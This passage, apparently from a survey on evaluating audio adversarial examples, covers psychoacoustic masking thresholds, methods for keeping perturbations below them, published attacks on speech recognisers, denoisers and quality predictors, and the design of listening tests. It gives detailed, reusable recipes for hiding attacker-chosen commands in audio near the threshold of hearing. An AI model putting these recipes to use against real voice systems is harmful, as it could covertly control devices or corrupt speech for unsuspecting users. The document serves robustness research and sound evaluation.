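Other sounds raise the threshold, an effect called masking. The physicist Harvey Fletcher measured how loud a tone had to be for listeners to detect it in a band of noise centred on the tone's frequency. Widening the band made the tone harder to detect, but only up to a certain width. The ear therefore works rather like a row of overlapping filters, each with a width called the critical band, and a sound mainly masks other sounds that fall within the same filter.

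The Bark scale counts frequency in critical bands:

b(f) = 13 · arctan(0.76 · f) + 3.5 · arctan((f / 7.5)²)

One Bark covers about 100 hertz at the bottom of the range, 160 hertz around 1,000 hertz and 600 hertz around 3,500 hertz. A loud sound also masks sounds outside its own band, especially at higher frequencies. The louder it is, the further up the masking extends.

A loud sound can also hide fainter sounds for about 100 milliseconds after it stops (post-masking) and about 20 milliseconds before it starts (pre-masking).

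### From a recording to a masking threshold

Qin and colleagues turn these facts into a limit in five steps.

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), with a new window starting every 512 samples. Taper each window at its edges and apply a Fourier transform. This gives 1,025 frequencies per window, 7.8 hertz apart. One frequency in one window is a cell.
2. Compute the power of each cell in decibels, p(k) = 10 · log₁₀ |s(k) / N|², where s(k) is the Fourier coefficient and N is 2,048. Then add the same constant to every cell so that the loudest one reaches 96 dB, which is about the range of 16-bit audio.
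3. Select the maskers. A cell is a masker if it is a local peak, exceeds the threshold in quiet and is the strongest cell within half a Bark. Add the power of its two neighbours to its own.
4. For each masker, with level P and Bark position m, compute the threshold T that it produces at every other position b, using the formula below.
5. Convert all these thresholds and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, add them up and convert the sum back. The result is the masking threshold θ.

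The formula for step 4 is

T(b) = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · m + slope · (b − m)

Below the masker's frequency, the slope is 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the slope is −27 + 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0), so a louder masker has a gentler slope. For example, a masker of 70 dB at 1,000 hertz lies at 8.5 Bark and produces these thresholds:

| Frequency | Distance from the masker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 34.6 dB |
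| 1,000 Hz | none | 61.6 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above | 45.7 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 Bark above | 29.8 dB |

The tester converts the perturbation to the same scale by adding the constant from step 2. On that scale, a perturbation of 40 dB at 1,170 hertz would be about 6 dB below the threshold while the masker sounds. In a silent pause, only the threshold in quiet applies. It is about 3 dB at this frequency, so the same perturbation would exceed it by about 37 dB.

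Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone. Noise masks more strongly than a tone does, so this choice sets a conservative limit.

The normalisation and the window length can both make the limit too loose. The printed formula takes the maximum over frequency only. Applied to each window separately, it would raise the faint room noise in a pause to 96 dB and allow a loud perturbation there, so the maximum should cover the whole recording. The window length matters because a word that begins partway through a window raises the threshold for the whole window, including the silence before the word. Overlap between windows reduces this effect, but noise can still become audible some tens of milliseconds before the word, a fault known as pre-echo, because pre-masking does not last that long.

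### Penalising the excess

One way to use the threshold is to add a penalty to the loss. Qin and colleagues minimise

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + α · average of max(p_δ − θ, 0)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy for the target phrase t, p_δ is the perturbation's level in a cell and α is a weight. If the threshold in a cell is 50 dB and the perturbation there is 56 dB, the cell contributes 6 to the sum. At 44 dB it contributes nothing, so the search gains nothing by making the perturbation quieter still.

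They found this difficult to minimise when the perturbation started large, so they split the search into two stages. The first stage ignores masking and resembles the penalty method of Carlini and Wagner. It takes 1,000 signed steps under a peak limit that starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. Every ten steps, the software runs the recogniser and multiplies the limit by 0.8 if the transcript matches the target.

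The second stage starts from this perturbation, removes the peak limit and takes 4,000 steps on the full expression. The weight α starts at 0.05. The software multiplies it by 1.2 every 20 steps if the attack is working, and by 0.8 every 50 steps if the attack is failing. The longer interval gives the search time to recover the phrase before the penalty weakens. Without a peak limit, the perturbation can grow under loud vowels while it shrinks in the pauses, so its peak may be higher than before.

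The attacked model was Lingvo, an encoder-decoder speech recogniser from Google. Each of 1,000 recordings of read English had its own target sentence, about as long as the original, and Lingvo output the exact target for all 1,000 altered recordings. By comparison, it transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings entirely correctly.

A penalty can still leave parts of the perturbation above the hearing threshold, and its units affect which parts. The logarithms made the gradients unstable, so the team removed them and compared powers instead of decibels. In these units, the cell that exceeds a 50 dB threshold by 6 dB adds about 298,000 to the penalty. A cell at 40 dB with a threshold of 10 dB adds only about 10,000, although it exceeds its threshold by 30 dB and is far more likely to be audible. Testers with this method should therefore report how many cells of the final perturbation exceed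 their thresholds, and by how much.

### Clipping each cell

Schwarzer and colleagues instead enforce the threshold as a hard limit within PGD. After each gradient step, the software computes the spectrum of δ and multiplies each cell by

min(1, 10^((θ − p_δ) / 20))

It leaves the phase unchanged and then converts the result back to a waveform. If a cell has a threshold of 50 dB and a perturbation of 56 dB, the excess is 6 dB, so it multiplies the amplitude by 10^(−6/20), or 0.50. If the tester lowers all thresholds by 12 dB as a safety margin, the threshold becomes 38 dB, the excess becomes 18 dB and the factor falls to 0.126. A cell already below its threshold stays as it is.

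As with simpler size limits, clipping gives a failure rate at a stated limit, while a penalty shows how little a successful attack needs to exceed the limit. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a method related to Qin's penalty on their denoisers, and it did less damage than clipping.

Because the windows overlap, the claim that every clipped perturbation meets the limit is only approximately true. Each sample belongs to more than one window, and if the software clips a frequency heavily in one window but not in the next, the reconstructed waveform combines the two results. A new Fourier transform can then show some time-frequency cells above their thresholds again. The remedy is to recompute the spectrum of the final file and, if necessary, clip it again or scale the whole perturbation down.

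Clipping also allows the limit to be stated as one number. In their attacks on a spoken-dialogue system, Shamsaie and Modarressi capped every cell at Δ decibels relative to its threshold and tested values of Δ from −20 to 0. On this scale, a 12 dB safety margin is Δ = −12.

### Allowing a tolerance

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues introduced masking to attacks on neural recognisers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser in which a neural network estimates the probability of short speech sounds and a separate search assembles them into words. They took their masking thresholds from the hearing model of an MP3 encoder.

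They applied the thresholds to the gradient instead of the perturbation. For each cell, the software computes the remaining headroom,

max(θ − p_δ + λ, 0)

where λ is a tolerance in decibels. It rescales the headroom to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the cell's gradient by the result, and by a second factor that is larger where the threshold is higher. In the cell with a threshold of 50 dB and a perturbation of 56 dB, a tolerance of 20 dB leaves 14 dB of headroom, so the perturbation can keep growing. With no tolerance the gradient becomes zero. This stops the search from pushing that cell any further, but nothing brings it back down to 50 dB, and changes to neighbouring cells can still raise it.

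The table gives results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate is against the attacker's phrase, so a low figure means a successful attack. The excess is the average over all cells. (The printed definition would measure unused headroom, but the text and the results fit excess.)

| Tolerance λ | WER against the target | Average excess | SNR, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
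| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Tightening the tolerance reduced the excess but made the attack much harder. Even at λ = 0, the average excess was 3.1 dB, so these perturbations did not stay below the thresholds. In the last two rows, reducing the tolerance from 20 dB to zero lowered the excess but worsened the SNR, which suggests why SNR is a poor guide to audibility. The comparison is a little loose because the SNR covers only successful attacks, while the excess covers all attacks.

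Attacks without a tolerance can still succeed, despite the 138.2% result. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues chose recordings and target phrases at random and allowed up to 5,000 steps. They made 100 attempts per setting, and the worst setting, music with no tolerance, had nine failures. But more steps also added noise. At a tolerance of 20 dB, going from 500 to 1,000 steps raised the average excess from 5.5 to 6.5 dB, so the team recommends raising the tolerance rather than searching longer.

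Choosing which part of the recording should carry each sound of the target phrase also helped. Spreading the phrase evenly gave a WER of 64.3% at a tolerance of 20 dB. Using Kaldi to find the best-fitting alignment reduced the WER to 36.4% and the average excess from 7.0 to 5.5 dB.

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies the same tolerance to denoisers and also limits the L2 norm. The following averages are for a denoiser that predicts the clean spectrum directly, with the norm limit at 10. The POLQA quality score here compares the altered input with the original, so a higher score means a less noticeable perturbation.

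| Tolerance λ | WER against the target | SNR | POLQA of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20% | 10.0 dB | 2.98 |
| 20 dB | 20% | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
| 10 dB | 49% | 12.1 dB | 3.05 |
| 0 dB | 137% | 7.9 dB | 2.55 |

Reducing the tolerance from 40 to 20 dB improved the input's quality, as predicted by POLQA, without weakening the attack. Reducing it further made the attack fail and lowered the predicted quality, probably because the unsuccessful search kept adding energy wherever it still had room until it reached the norm limit. Since the method scales the gradient and not the perturbation, a tolerance of zero does not guarantee a quiet perturbation.

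### Attacking denoisers below the threshold

To stay well below the masking threshold, Schwarzer and colleagues changed the calculation in three ways. They fixed the conversion from sample values to sound level in advance instead of setting the loudest cell to 96 dB. They also added masking across time and lowered all thresholds by 12 dB.

For masking across time, each threshold also applies to nearby windows at the same frequency, with a strength that decays with distance. After a sound (post-masking), the strength is multiplied by e^(−0.02t), where t is in milliseconds, so 37% remains at 50 milliseconds, and the effect ends at 100. Before a sound (pre-masking), the factor is e^(−0.16t), so 20% remains at 10 milliseconds, and the effect ends at 20. The final threshold in each cell is the largest that applies there. The windows last 32 milliseconds, a quarter of the length that Qin and colleagues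 used, and start every 16 milliseconds, so pre-masking reaches back one window and post-masking reaches forward six.

Time masking raises the limit near loud sounds, so the search can put more of the perturbation there instead of elsewhere. The 12 dB margin lowers the limit. The team added it because listeners in both earlier studies could still detect some of the perturbations. That is weaker evidence against the thresholds than it seems, because Schönherr's perturbations exceeded them and Qin's penalty allowed some excess, which the listeners may have heard. The team chose its settings by hand while listening to the results, and did not derive the 12 dB from a measurement of hearing.

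To see what each part of the limit contributed, they attacked one recording on one denoiser, Demucs, under five limits, running 5,000 steps for each. They measured damage as the change in STOI, the intelligibility score, from the denoiser's input to its output. Their full method gave a change of about −1.1. They then adjusted each of three simpler limits to the tightest setting that did at least as much damage.

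| Limit | Setting | Adjusted to equal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest amplitude in any cell | 0.04 | yes |
| L2 norm over all cells | 18 | yes |
| Frequency masking only | thresholds lowered by 8.4 dB | yes |
| Frequency masking as in Qin and colleagues | thresholds not lowered | no |
| Frequency and time masking | thresholds lowered by 12 dB | reference |

Without time masking, the margin had to shrink by 3.6 dB, from 12 to 8.4 dB, for the perturbation to do the same damage. The team reported that the unadjusted thresholds produced the most noticeable artefacts, but those thresholds also allowed more damage than the other limits (a change of about −1.4), so their audibility isn't directly comparable. The team judged that the two norm limits left energy at frequencies and moments where people notice it, but they based this on a single recording and their own listening.

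The main experiment covered four denoisers, with 20 recordings per condition. The conditions ranged from severe background noise to almost none, with and without reverberation. The figures below are for recordings with reverberation and noise 30 dB below the speech, with 5,000 steps for every model.

| Denoiser | Parameters | Change in STOI, normal input | Change in STOI, attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
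| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 million | +0.035 | −0.338 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 million | +0.057 | −1.034 |
| Demucs | 33.5 million | +0.031 | −1.082 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 million | +0.036 | −1.258 |

STOI cannot exceed 1, so an average change below −1 means that the average output scored below zero. The output's loudness no longer rose and fell with that of the speech. Three of the four denoisers, including the largest and the smallest, turned understandable speech into gibberish, so size did not protect a model from the attack. Full-SubNet+ did better, but its gradients were numerically unstable during the search, so its score is poor evidence of robustness.

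The attack worked almost as well on nearly clean speech, with noise 70 dB below it and no reverberation, where little but the speech itself could hide a perturbation. The team repeated the tests with margins of 8 and 16 dB, also shortening post-masking for the stricter one. The stricter limit reduced the damage, especially on recordings without reverberation, but the attack still caused substantial damage on average at all three settings. Small errors in the hearing model would therefore not overturn the finding that these denoisers are vulnerable to quiet perturbations.

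### Where the hearing model can be wrong

A small error in the threshold matters more for the claim that nobody can hear the perturbation than it does in audio coding, where the thresholds come from. Coding noise is a by-product of rounding, but a gradient search shapes the perturbation to suit the speech model and can exploit any time-frequency cell where the limit is too high.

The attacks described here can allow more noise than an encoder would, partly because they compare the threshold with each cell separately, while an encoder compares it with the total noise in a critical band. Around 1,000 hertz, one critical band contains about 20 of Qin's cells. If the perturbation reaches the threshold in every cell, its total power is 20 times that of a single cell, or 13 dB more (a little less in practice, because neighbouring cells overlap). With Schwarzer's shorter windows, the band contains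 five cells and the increase is 7 dB. Two testers who report the same limit relative to the threshold can therefore allow quite different amounts of noise.

The formula is also permissive at frequencies close to a masker. At 1,000 hertz, it allows a perturbation only 8.4 dB below the masker. Two steady tones close in frequency produce beats, a regular rise and fall in loudness. If the tones are one cell apart, their combined level swings by about 7 dB nearly eight times a second, which a listener may well notice without hearing a second tone. Lowering the limit by a 12 dB margin reduces the swing to less than 2 dB. This reduction is a better argument for a margin than the earlier listening results.

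Audibility also depends on duration. Listeners can detect a 200-millisecond tone at a level about 10 dB lower than a 20-millisecond tone. A calculation that treats each window separately doesn't account for this, so it may allow a steady perturbation that is audible even though a short burst at the same level would not be.

Whether the limit works also depends on playback volume. Setting the loudest cell to 96 dB assumes very loud playback. Where only the threshold in quiet applies, turning the volume down makes the perturbation harder to hear, and turning it up beyond the assumed level can make it audible. Above a masker's frequency, however, turning the volume down can make the limit too loose, because quieter sounds mask less of the range above them. Suppose the calculation puts a masker at 90 dB and 1,000 hertz, which allows a perturbation of about 65 dB at 1,350 hertz. If the listener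 turns the volume down by 26 dB, a perturbation exactly at that limit arrives at 39 dB, but the same formula gives a threshold of only 19 dB for the quieter masker, so the perturbation is now 20 dB too loud.

Finally, the formulas describe an average listener. Some people have more sensitive hearing, and inner-ear damage can change how well a person separates neighbouring frequencies. Even for one person, a hearing threshold is the level at which they detect a sound in a stated share of trials, often half, so they will sometimes hear a perturbation slightly below it.

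### The case for simple norms

A norm doesn't have these calibration problems. Anyone can compute a peak or L2 norm from the original and altered files in one line of code, and clipping the samples enforces a peak limit exactly. A masking threshold depends on the window length, the rules for choosing maskers, the assumed volume and the safety margin, and the studies above differ on nearly all of these. The 2025 speech-enhancement study used a public implementation, so other testers can at least compute the same thresholds.

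Norms also make models easier to compare. A masking limit allows larger changes in some recordings than in others, so the failure rate depends on the recordings as well as the model. With a tolerance of 10 dB and 500 steps, Schönherr and colleagues measured word error rates against the target text of 93% for speech and 60% for music. If one recogniser were tested on speech and another on music, this gap could be mistaken for a difference between the recognisers. A peak limit fixes how far the search can change each sample, though the recording still affects the result.

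A norm limit can be enough for easier attacks. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that norm limits keep perturbations imperceptible in attacks on speaker verification and in untargeted or single-word attacks on recognisers. Masking becomes more useful when the attacker wants the recogniser to output a whole chosen sentence, which takes a stronger perturbation. A developer who only wants to know whether a small change can ruin a transcript may not need the change to be inaudible, as long as people still hear the same words.

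In the 2025 study, the norm limit had more influence on predicted audibility than the tolerance. With the tolerance fixed at 20 dB, reducing the L2 limit from 15 to 3 raised the input's POLQA score from 2.26 to 4.59, a much wider range than in the table above. It also raised the WER against the target from 17% to 117%. An L2 limit of 6 gave a POLQA score of 4.03 and a WER of 45%.

The choice of limit therefore depends on the claim. To compare two versions of a model, a tester can fix a norm and the set of recordings. To claim that people won't notice the attack, the tester needs a masking limit and should also report the resulting peak and SNR so that others can compare the perturbation with theirs. A tester can also enforce both limits by clipping each time-frequency cell to its masking threshold and then scaling the whole waveform down to the L2 limit. The scaling lowers every cell by the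 same number of decibels, so all of them stay within their thresholds.

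## Checking with listeners that the examples are still valid

A masking threshold only predicts what people will hear, so a tester has to check the prediction with listeners. Otherwise, an apparent failure may be a correct transcript of speech that the perturbation has changed.

### Two standards

A perturbation is inaudible if listeners can't tell the altered recording from the original, even when they hear both. It is meaning-preserving if they still hear the same words, or the same speaker if the model identifies speakers, even if they notice hiss or crackle. An inaudible perturbation is also meaning-preserving, because people who hear no difference will give the same answer for both recordings.

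Most claims about robustness need only the weaker standard, because they in effect compare the model with people who still get the words right.

If a paper claims that an attacker could hide a command in a recording without anyone noticing, how well the command must be hidden depends on what the victim can hear. Someone who plays a podcast once has no clean copy to compare it with, so the recording only has to avoid sounding suspicious on its own. If the paper claims that nobody could detect the change even with the original at hand, the change must be completely inaudible.

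The model's task also determines what to ask listeners. For a speaker identification model, they should judge whether the voice still belongs to the same person, since a perturbation could disguise the voice while leaving the words clear. For a model that rates sound quality, almost any audible change alters the correct rating, so an example is usually valid only if listeners can't hear the perturbation.

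### What each kind of listening test measures

| Test | Listener's task | Expected result if the change is inaudible |
|---|---|---|
| Single clip | Say whether a recording contains noise | Same rate as for clean clips |
| Pair | Pick the original from two versions | 50% correct |
| Same or different | Say whether two recordings differ | Same rate as for identical pairs |
| ABX | Hear A and B, then say which of them X is a copy of | 50% correct |
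| Transcription | Write down the words | Same accuracy as for clean clips |

A single-clip test shows whether a listener who doesn't have the original would notice anything. The results of this test and of a same-or-different test both depend on how readily people report noise. People sometimes report noise in clean recordings and differences between identical ones, so both tests need clean controls.

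Pair and ABX tests largely avoid this problem because the listener has to make a choice that has one right answer. In a pair test, though, a listener may hear a difference clearly and still pick the wrong version as the original. In an ABX test, the listener only has to match sounds.

A simple correction for guessing makes the tests easier to compare. Suppose listeners hear the change in a share d of trials and guess in the rest. In a pair or ABX test they will be right in d + (1 − d)/2 of trials, so a score of 66% means d = 32%. In the other two detection tests, d is

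(rate on altered clips − rate on controls) / (1 − rate on controls)

where the rate is how often people report noise or a difference. The model is crude, since real listeners are often half sure, but it puts the results on one scale.

### Two studies of masked perturbations

Qin and colleagues ran the best-known listening study in this field. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person took one of three 20-task tests and could replay the clips as often as they liked. The researchers asked participants to use headphones. The clips came from 100 recordings. Each recording had a masked version and a norm-limited version made with Carlini and Wagner's method, both targeting the same phrase.

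| Result | No perturbation | Masked | Norm-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners report noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listeners pick the original from a pair | – | 66% | 82% |
| Listeners call the pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

After correction for guessing, listeners heard the masked perturbation in an estimated 5%, 32% and 11% of trials in the three tests, and the norm-limited perturbation in 58%, 64% and 72%. The norm-limited perturbation was easy to hear in all three tests, but results for the masked one varied.

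The team found no significant difference between the 23% and the 19%, but the test could have missed a real difference. About 26 people took each test, so if the tasks were split evenly among the three kinds of clip, each percentage is based on about 170 answers. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference would run from about −5 to 13 points, even if every answer were independent. In the pair test, listeners did clearly better than chance. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title therefore fits a clip that people hear alone, but not one they can compare with the original. Masking was still a large improvement over limiting the norm. When listeners compared the two altered versions directly, they preferred the masked one 83% of the time, about as often as they preferred the clean recording to the norm-limited one.

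Practice helped slightly, with listeners about 3% better at telling altered from clean clips in the second half of a test. The other clips in a test affect listeners' judgments more. Qin and colleagues repeated the tests with stronger perturbations, designed to survive simulated room echoes. These were clearly audible, with listeners reporting noise in 100% of the clips without masking and 83% with it. They reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19% in the earlier tests, which the team attributes to clean recordings sounding cleaner beside obviously noisy ones. When comparing pairs of clips, listeners identified the original 97% of the time without masking and 89% with it, and judged 95% and 71% of the pairs to be different.

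In a later study, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) found masked perturbations much easier to hear. They attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser and asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge the results on their own devices. About two thirds used headphones. In each of the first three tests below, each person heard two clips or pairs per condition. For the quality ranking, listeners ordered four attacked versions of a recording from best (1) to worst (4).

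| Result | Original | Masked | Norm-limited | Masked, for room echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners call the clip clean | 82% | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| Listeners call the pair identical | 90% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Listeners pick the original from a pair | – | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Average quality rank | – | 1.18 | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Average SNR | – | 7.1 dB | 22.7 dB | 3.6 dB |

Listeners ranked the masked version well above the norm-limited one, although its perturbation had about 37 times the energy. This is good evidence that masking predicts audibility better than SNR does. The table also shows why the pair test can mislead. For the norm-limited pairs, listeners picked the altered version as the original in one answer out of five, even though nobody called the two versions identical.

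The disagreement is more likely to come from stronger perturbations in the second study than from listeners who were quicker to report noise, because the two groups called almost the same share of unaltered clips clean (81% and 82%). At an SNR of 7 dB, the second study's perturbations had almost half the amplitude of the speech. Ettenhofer and colleagues did not treat every masker as a tone, so their thresholds allowed more perturbation than those of Qin and colleagues. They also applied the masking penalty from the first step instead of starting from a small perturbation that already worked, which may have left more energy above the thresholds. The published figures can't confirm this explanation, because the 2019 paper gives no SNR and neither paper reports how far its final perturbations exceeded the thresholds.

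The second test may also have been easier. The audio player displayed a small picture of each waveform, so listeners might have been able to see noise in a pause. Some listeners were colleagues who may have known what such attacks sound like. With only two clips per condition, one unusually noisy clip could also change a percentage by tens of points. The norm-limited perturbations were easier to detect in this test too, which suggests that something other than masking contributed, but that attack also differed between the studies. We can't tell from these study designs how much each factor contributed.

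### Whether people still hear the same words

Evidence for the weaker standard is more consistent. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) used a gradient-free method to perturb one-word commands. They asked 200 native English speakers to listen to 20 clean and 20 altered clips and choose the word from a list of ten. Listeners recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the altered ones, and heard none of the altered clips as the word the attacker wanted. That last result matters as much as the accuracy, because it rules out the possibility that the altered clips sounded like the attacker's word to people too. However, choosing from ten words is easier than transcribing free speech.

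These perturbations were probably audible, since 38.5% of participants called the altered clips a little noisy and 10.5% called them noisy. The paper gives no such figures for the clean clips, so it isn't clear how much of this noise came from the attack. Only 7% of participants attributed the noise to the recordings themselves rather than to their loudspeakers or something else, and that may be good enough for an attacker.

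Ettenhofer and colleagues asked listeners to freely transcribe what they heard, including any words in the background. Everyone transcribed the main sentence correctly in every version. Three people noticed other words, and one of them correctly heard "please" from the target phrase "Please open the door" in the norm-limited version. But each person transcribed only one of the five versions, so there were only about five answers per version. Five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true error rate as high as 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of listeners would mishear, a tester needs 59 answers without an error, and these should cover many recordings.

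Attacks on denoisers need an additional check, because the model's output is also sound. Schwarzer and colleagues had 15 audio and multimedia researchers transcribe 18 five-second clips, made up of six attacked inputs, six denoiser outputs for unattacked inputs, and six denoiser outputs for attacked inputs. The clips covered two levels of background noise and three denoisers, leaving out the more resistant Full-SubNet+. No listener heard the same sentence in more than one of these forms, because someone who had understood the clean version might recognise the words in the damaged one. The team also chose sentences made of common words, so that second-language speakers would not lose points for vocabulary.

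Listeners' word accuracy was close to zero on the denoisers' outputs for attacked inputs. They understood the attacked inputs themselves reasonably well, so the perturbation had not drowned out the words. They also understood the normal outputs reasonably well, so the denoisers would have worked without the attack. The team therefore required the attacked outputs to be worse than both. With 95% confidence, accuracy on the attacked outputs was at least 46.4 percentage points lower than on the attacked inputs and at least 45.8 points lower than on the normal outputs. Although the study was small, gaps this large leave little doubt that the examples preserved the meaning and that the failures were real.

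### How much a small study can say about inaudibility

The same 15 researchers then took an ABX test, each hearing the same 12 pairs of clips, and scored 59% on average. For this study, the team lowered the masking thresholds by 16 dB instead of the 12 dB used in its main experiments, so the result doesn't directly cover the perturbations in those experiments.

If the 15 × 12 = 180 answers were independent, the standard error under pure guessing would be √(0.25/180), or 3.7 percentage points. The score would then be

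z = (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.037 ≈ 2.4

standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time, so a tester would conclude that people can hear the perturbations.

The answers are not independent, however. Suppose four of the 12 clips contain a faint crackle and listeners get them right 77% of the time, while the perturbation in the other eight is inaudible. The average is 59%, but another sample of 12 clips might contain one crackling clip or seven. More listeners would not reduce this uncertainty, because they would all hear the same 12 clips. Differences in hearing between listeners have a similar effect.

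Schwarzer and colleagues allowed for both with a method called the pigeonhole bootstrap.

1. Draw 15 listeners at random from the 15, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 12 clips in the same way.
3. Average the answers that the drawn listeners gave to the drawn clips.
4. Repeat this many times and find the value that only 5% of the averages fall below.

The lower 95% bound was 47.8%, which is below 50%, so the result is not significant. The bound implies a standard error of about 6.8 points, 1.8 times what it would be if the answers were independent.

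This method is deliberately cautious. It counts ordinary chance variation roughly three times, once when it redraws the listeners, once when it redraws the clips and once through the combination. Even if all the answers were independent, it would give a standard error up to √3 (about 1.7) times too large, so much of the widening would have appeared without any clustering. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a significant result, and report large differences between listeners and between clips. From these numbers, I think some people could hear some of the perturbations.

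In any case, a non-significant result would not show that the change is inaudible. If the interval is roughly symmetrical, its upper end is near 70%, which corresponds to hearing the change in 40% of trials. To support a claim of inaudibility, a tester has to choose the highest score that would still count as inaudible and show that the interval's upper end is below it. With a limit of 60%, this takes about 155 independent answers for an 80% chance of success if nobody can hear the change. With the pigeonhole bootstrap, it takes about 340. A limit of 55% requires four times as many.

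*On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples* (Lin, Tseng and Tsao, 2022) treated a non-significant result as evidence of inaudibility. In its listening test, 35 people each heard 30 pairs of clips, of which 21 contained an altered clip and nine were identical, and judged whether the two clips in each pair differed. Participants got between 8 and 17 answers right. None scored significantly above the 15 expected from random guessing, so the paper concluded that the perturbations were probably imperceptible. The baseline of 15 was also a problem, because a listener who heard no differences could answer "same" every time and score only nine.

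But someone who hears no difference in a same-or-different test will answer "identical" rather than guess at random, which here gives nine correct answers. A careful listener who never reported a false difference and heard eight of the 21 perturbations would score 17, and this analysis would class that person as guessing. To reach significance, such a listener would have needed at least 20 correct answers, which means hearing 11 of the 21 perturbations. It would be better to compare how often people reported a difference in altered pairs and in identical ones. The paper gives only part of this information, but that part is somewhat reassuring. At least 25 of the 35 participants called each pair identical, and one of the two pairs that drew the most reports of a difference was actually identical.

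### A model whose right answer depends on fine detail

UTMOS is a neural network that predicts the average rating, from 1 to 5, that people would give a recording's quality. Researchers use it widely to evaluate synthetic voices. Huang and Toda (2026) point out in *Attacking UTMOS* that a little added noise changes a recording's quality without changing the words or the speaker's identity, so a lower score may be correct.

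The attacks on UTMOS started from 30 good recordings of different speakers and used two kinds of search. One was meant to lower the predicted score while keeping the recording close to the original, and the other was meant to damage the sound while preserving the score. Each search ran for 50 steps and changed either the waveform, a mel spectrogram that a vocoder turned back into sound, or the internal representation of EnCodec, a neural audio codec.

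Fourteen listeners rated results from the first search, with ten recordings per condition. "Strong" and "weak" below describe the penalty for moving away from the original. The last column is the fall in the UTMOS score minus the fall in the listeners' rating, both relative to the original recordings.

| Recordings | UTMOS | Listeners | PESQ | Excess fall in UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 | 4.50 | – |
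| Random noise | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.32 | −0.66 |
| Waveform, strong | 3.12 | 3.61 | 3.58 | 0.33 |
| Waveform, weak | 1.50 | 2.69 | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Mel spectrogram, strong | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.34 | −0.08 |
| Mel spectrogram, weak | 1.35 | 1.96 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| EnCodec, strong | 2.01 | 3.50 | 3.41 | 1.33 |
| EnCodec, weak | 1.36 | 3.11 | 3.21 | 1.59 |

The strong mel spectrogram attack cut the score predicted by UTMOS by more than two points, but listeners' ratings fell just as far, so the prediction was accurate. Without those ratings, the attack would have looked successful. The EnCodec attacks did expose an error. UTMOS gave recordings from the weak version scores close to the bottom of the scale, while listeners rated them near the middle.

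All the attacked recordings sounded significantly worse than the originals, and Huang and Toda concluded that a fully quality-preserving attack was not achievable against UTMOS. The waveform search gives limited support for this conclusion. It used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and no peak limit, so its first step moved most samples by about 0.01 of full scale, which is similar in size to the random noise in the table. The UTMOS and PESQ scores both fell sharply at that first step and were recovering for the rest of the search. Smaller steps under a tight limit might have found a quieter perturbation. Lin and colleagues did limit the peak, to 30 dB below that of the speech, when they attacked DNSMOS, another quality predictor. One perturbation at −36 dB lowered the three DNSMOS scores for a recording from about 4 to about 1. It remains uncertain whether inaudible changes can mislead these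 predictors, because the search was weak in the first study and the listening analysis was weak in the second.

The reverse test was more successful. Random noise lowers both the UTMOS score and the perceived quality, as it should. But all three versions of the second search found heavily damaged recordings that scored close to the original. When the search worked on the waveform, its first step added strong white noise and the score fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise, sample by sample, until the score recovered, although the recording still sounded bad. A valid example here has to sound different from the original, so the listening check is the opposite of the usual one. Huang and Toda relied on PESQ and their own listening for this part rather than a panel, which is only a small weakness because the damage was so severe.

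### Automatic scores in place of listeners

PESQ, the Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality, is a fixed formula that compares a recording with its original and gives a score up to about 4.5. In the UTMOS study, PESQ scores had a correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.90 across individual recordings and 0.96 across the eight conditions. The correlation across conditions is about the same for the six attacks alone, so it doesn't depend on the very good and very bad recordings. PESQ is therefore useful for choosing settings and discarding obviously bad examples before a listening test. It is less reliable for finer judgements. The weak waveform attack and the strong mel spectrogram attack had almost identical PESQ scores, 2.35 and 2.34, but listeners rated them 2.69 and 2.24.

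High scores also need to support the specific claim being made. *TransferBreaker* reports automatic scores for about four hours of altered Polish speech at 27 dB, without a listening test. The average STOI was 0.97 out of 1, which suggests that people would still understand the words. The average PESQ was 3.0. In the UTMOS study, recordings with slightly higher PESQ scores, 3.2 to 3.4, received ratings 1.0 to 1.4 points below the originals, so a PESQ of 3.0 is poor support for calling a perturbation "nearly imperceptible". The paper also says that the noise may be faintly audible in pauses. Its scores are consistent with the weaker standard that the words remain understandable, which is all that its claims about word error rates require.

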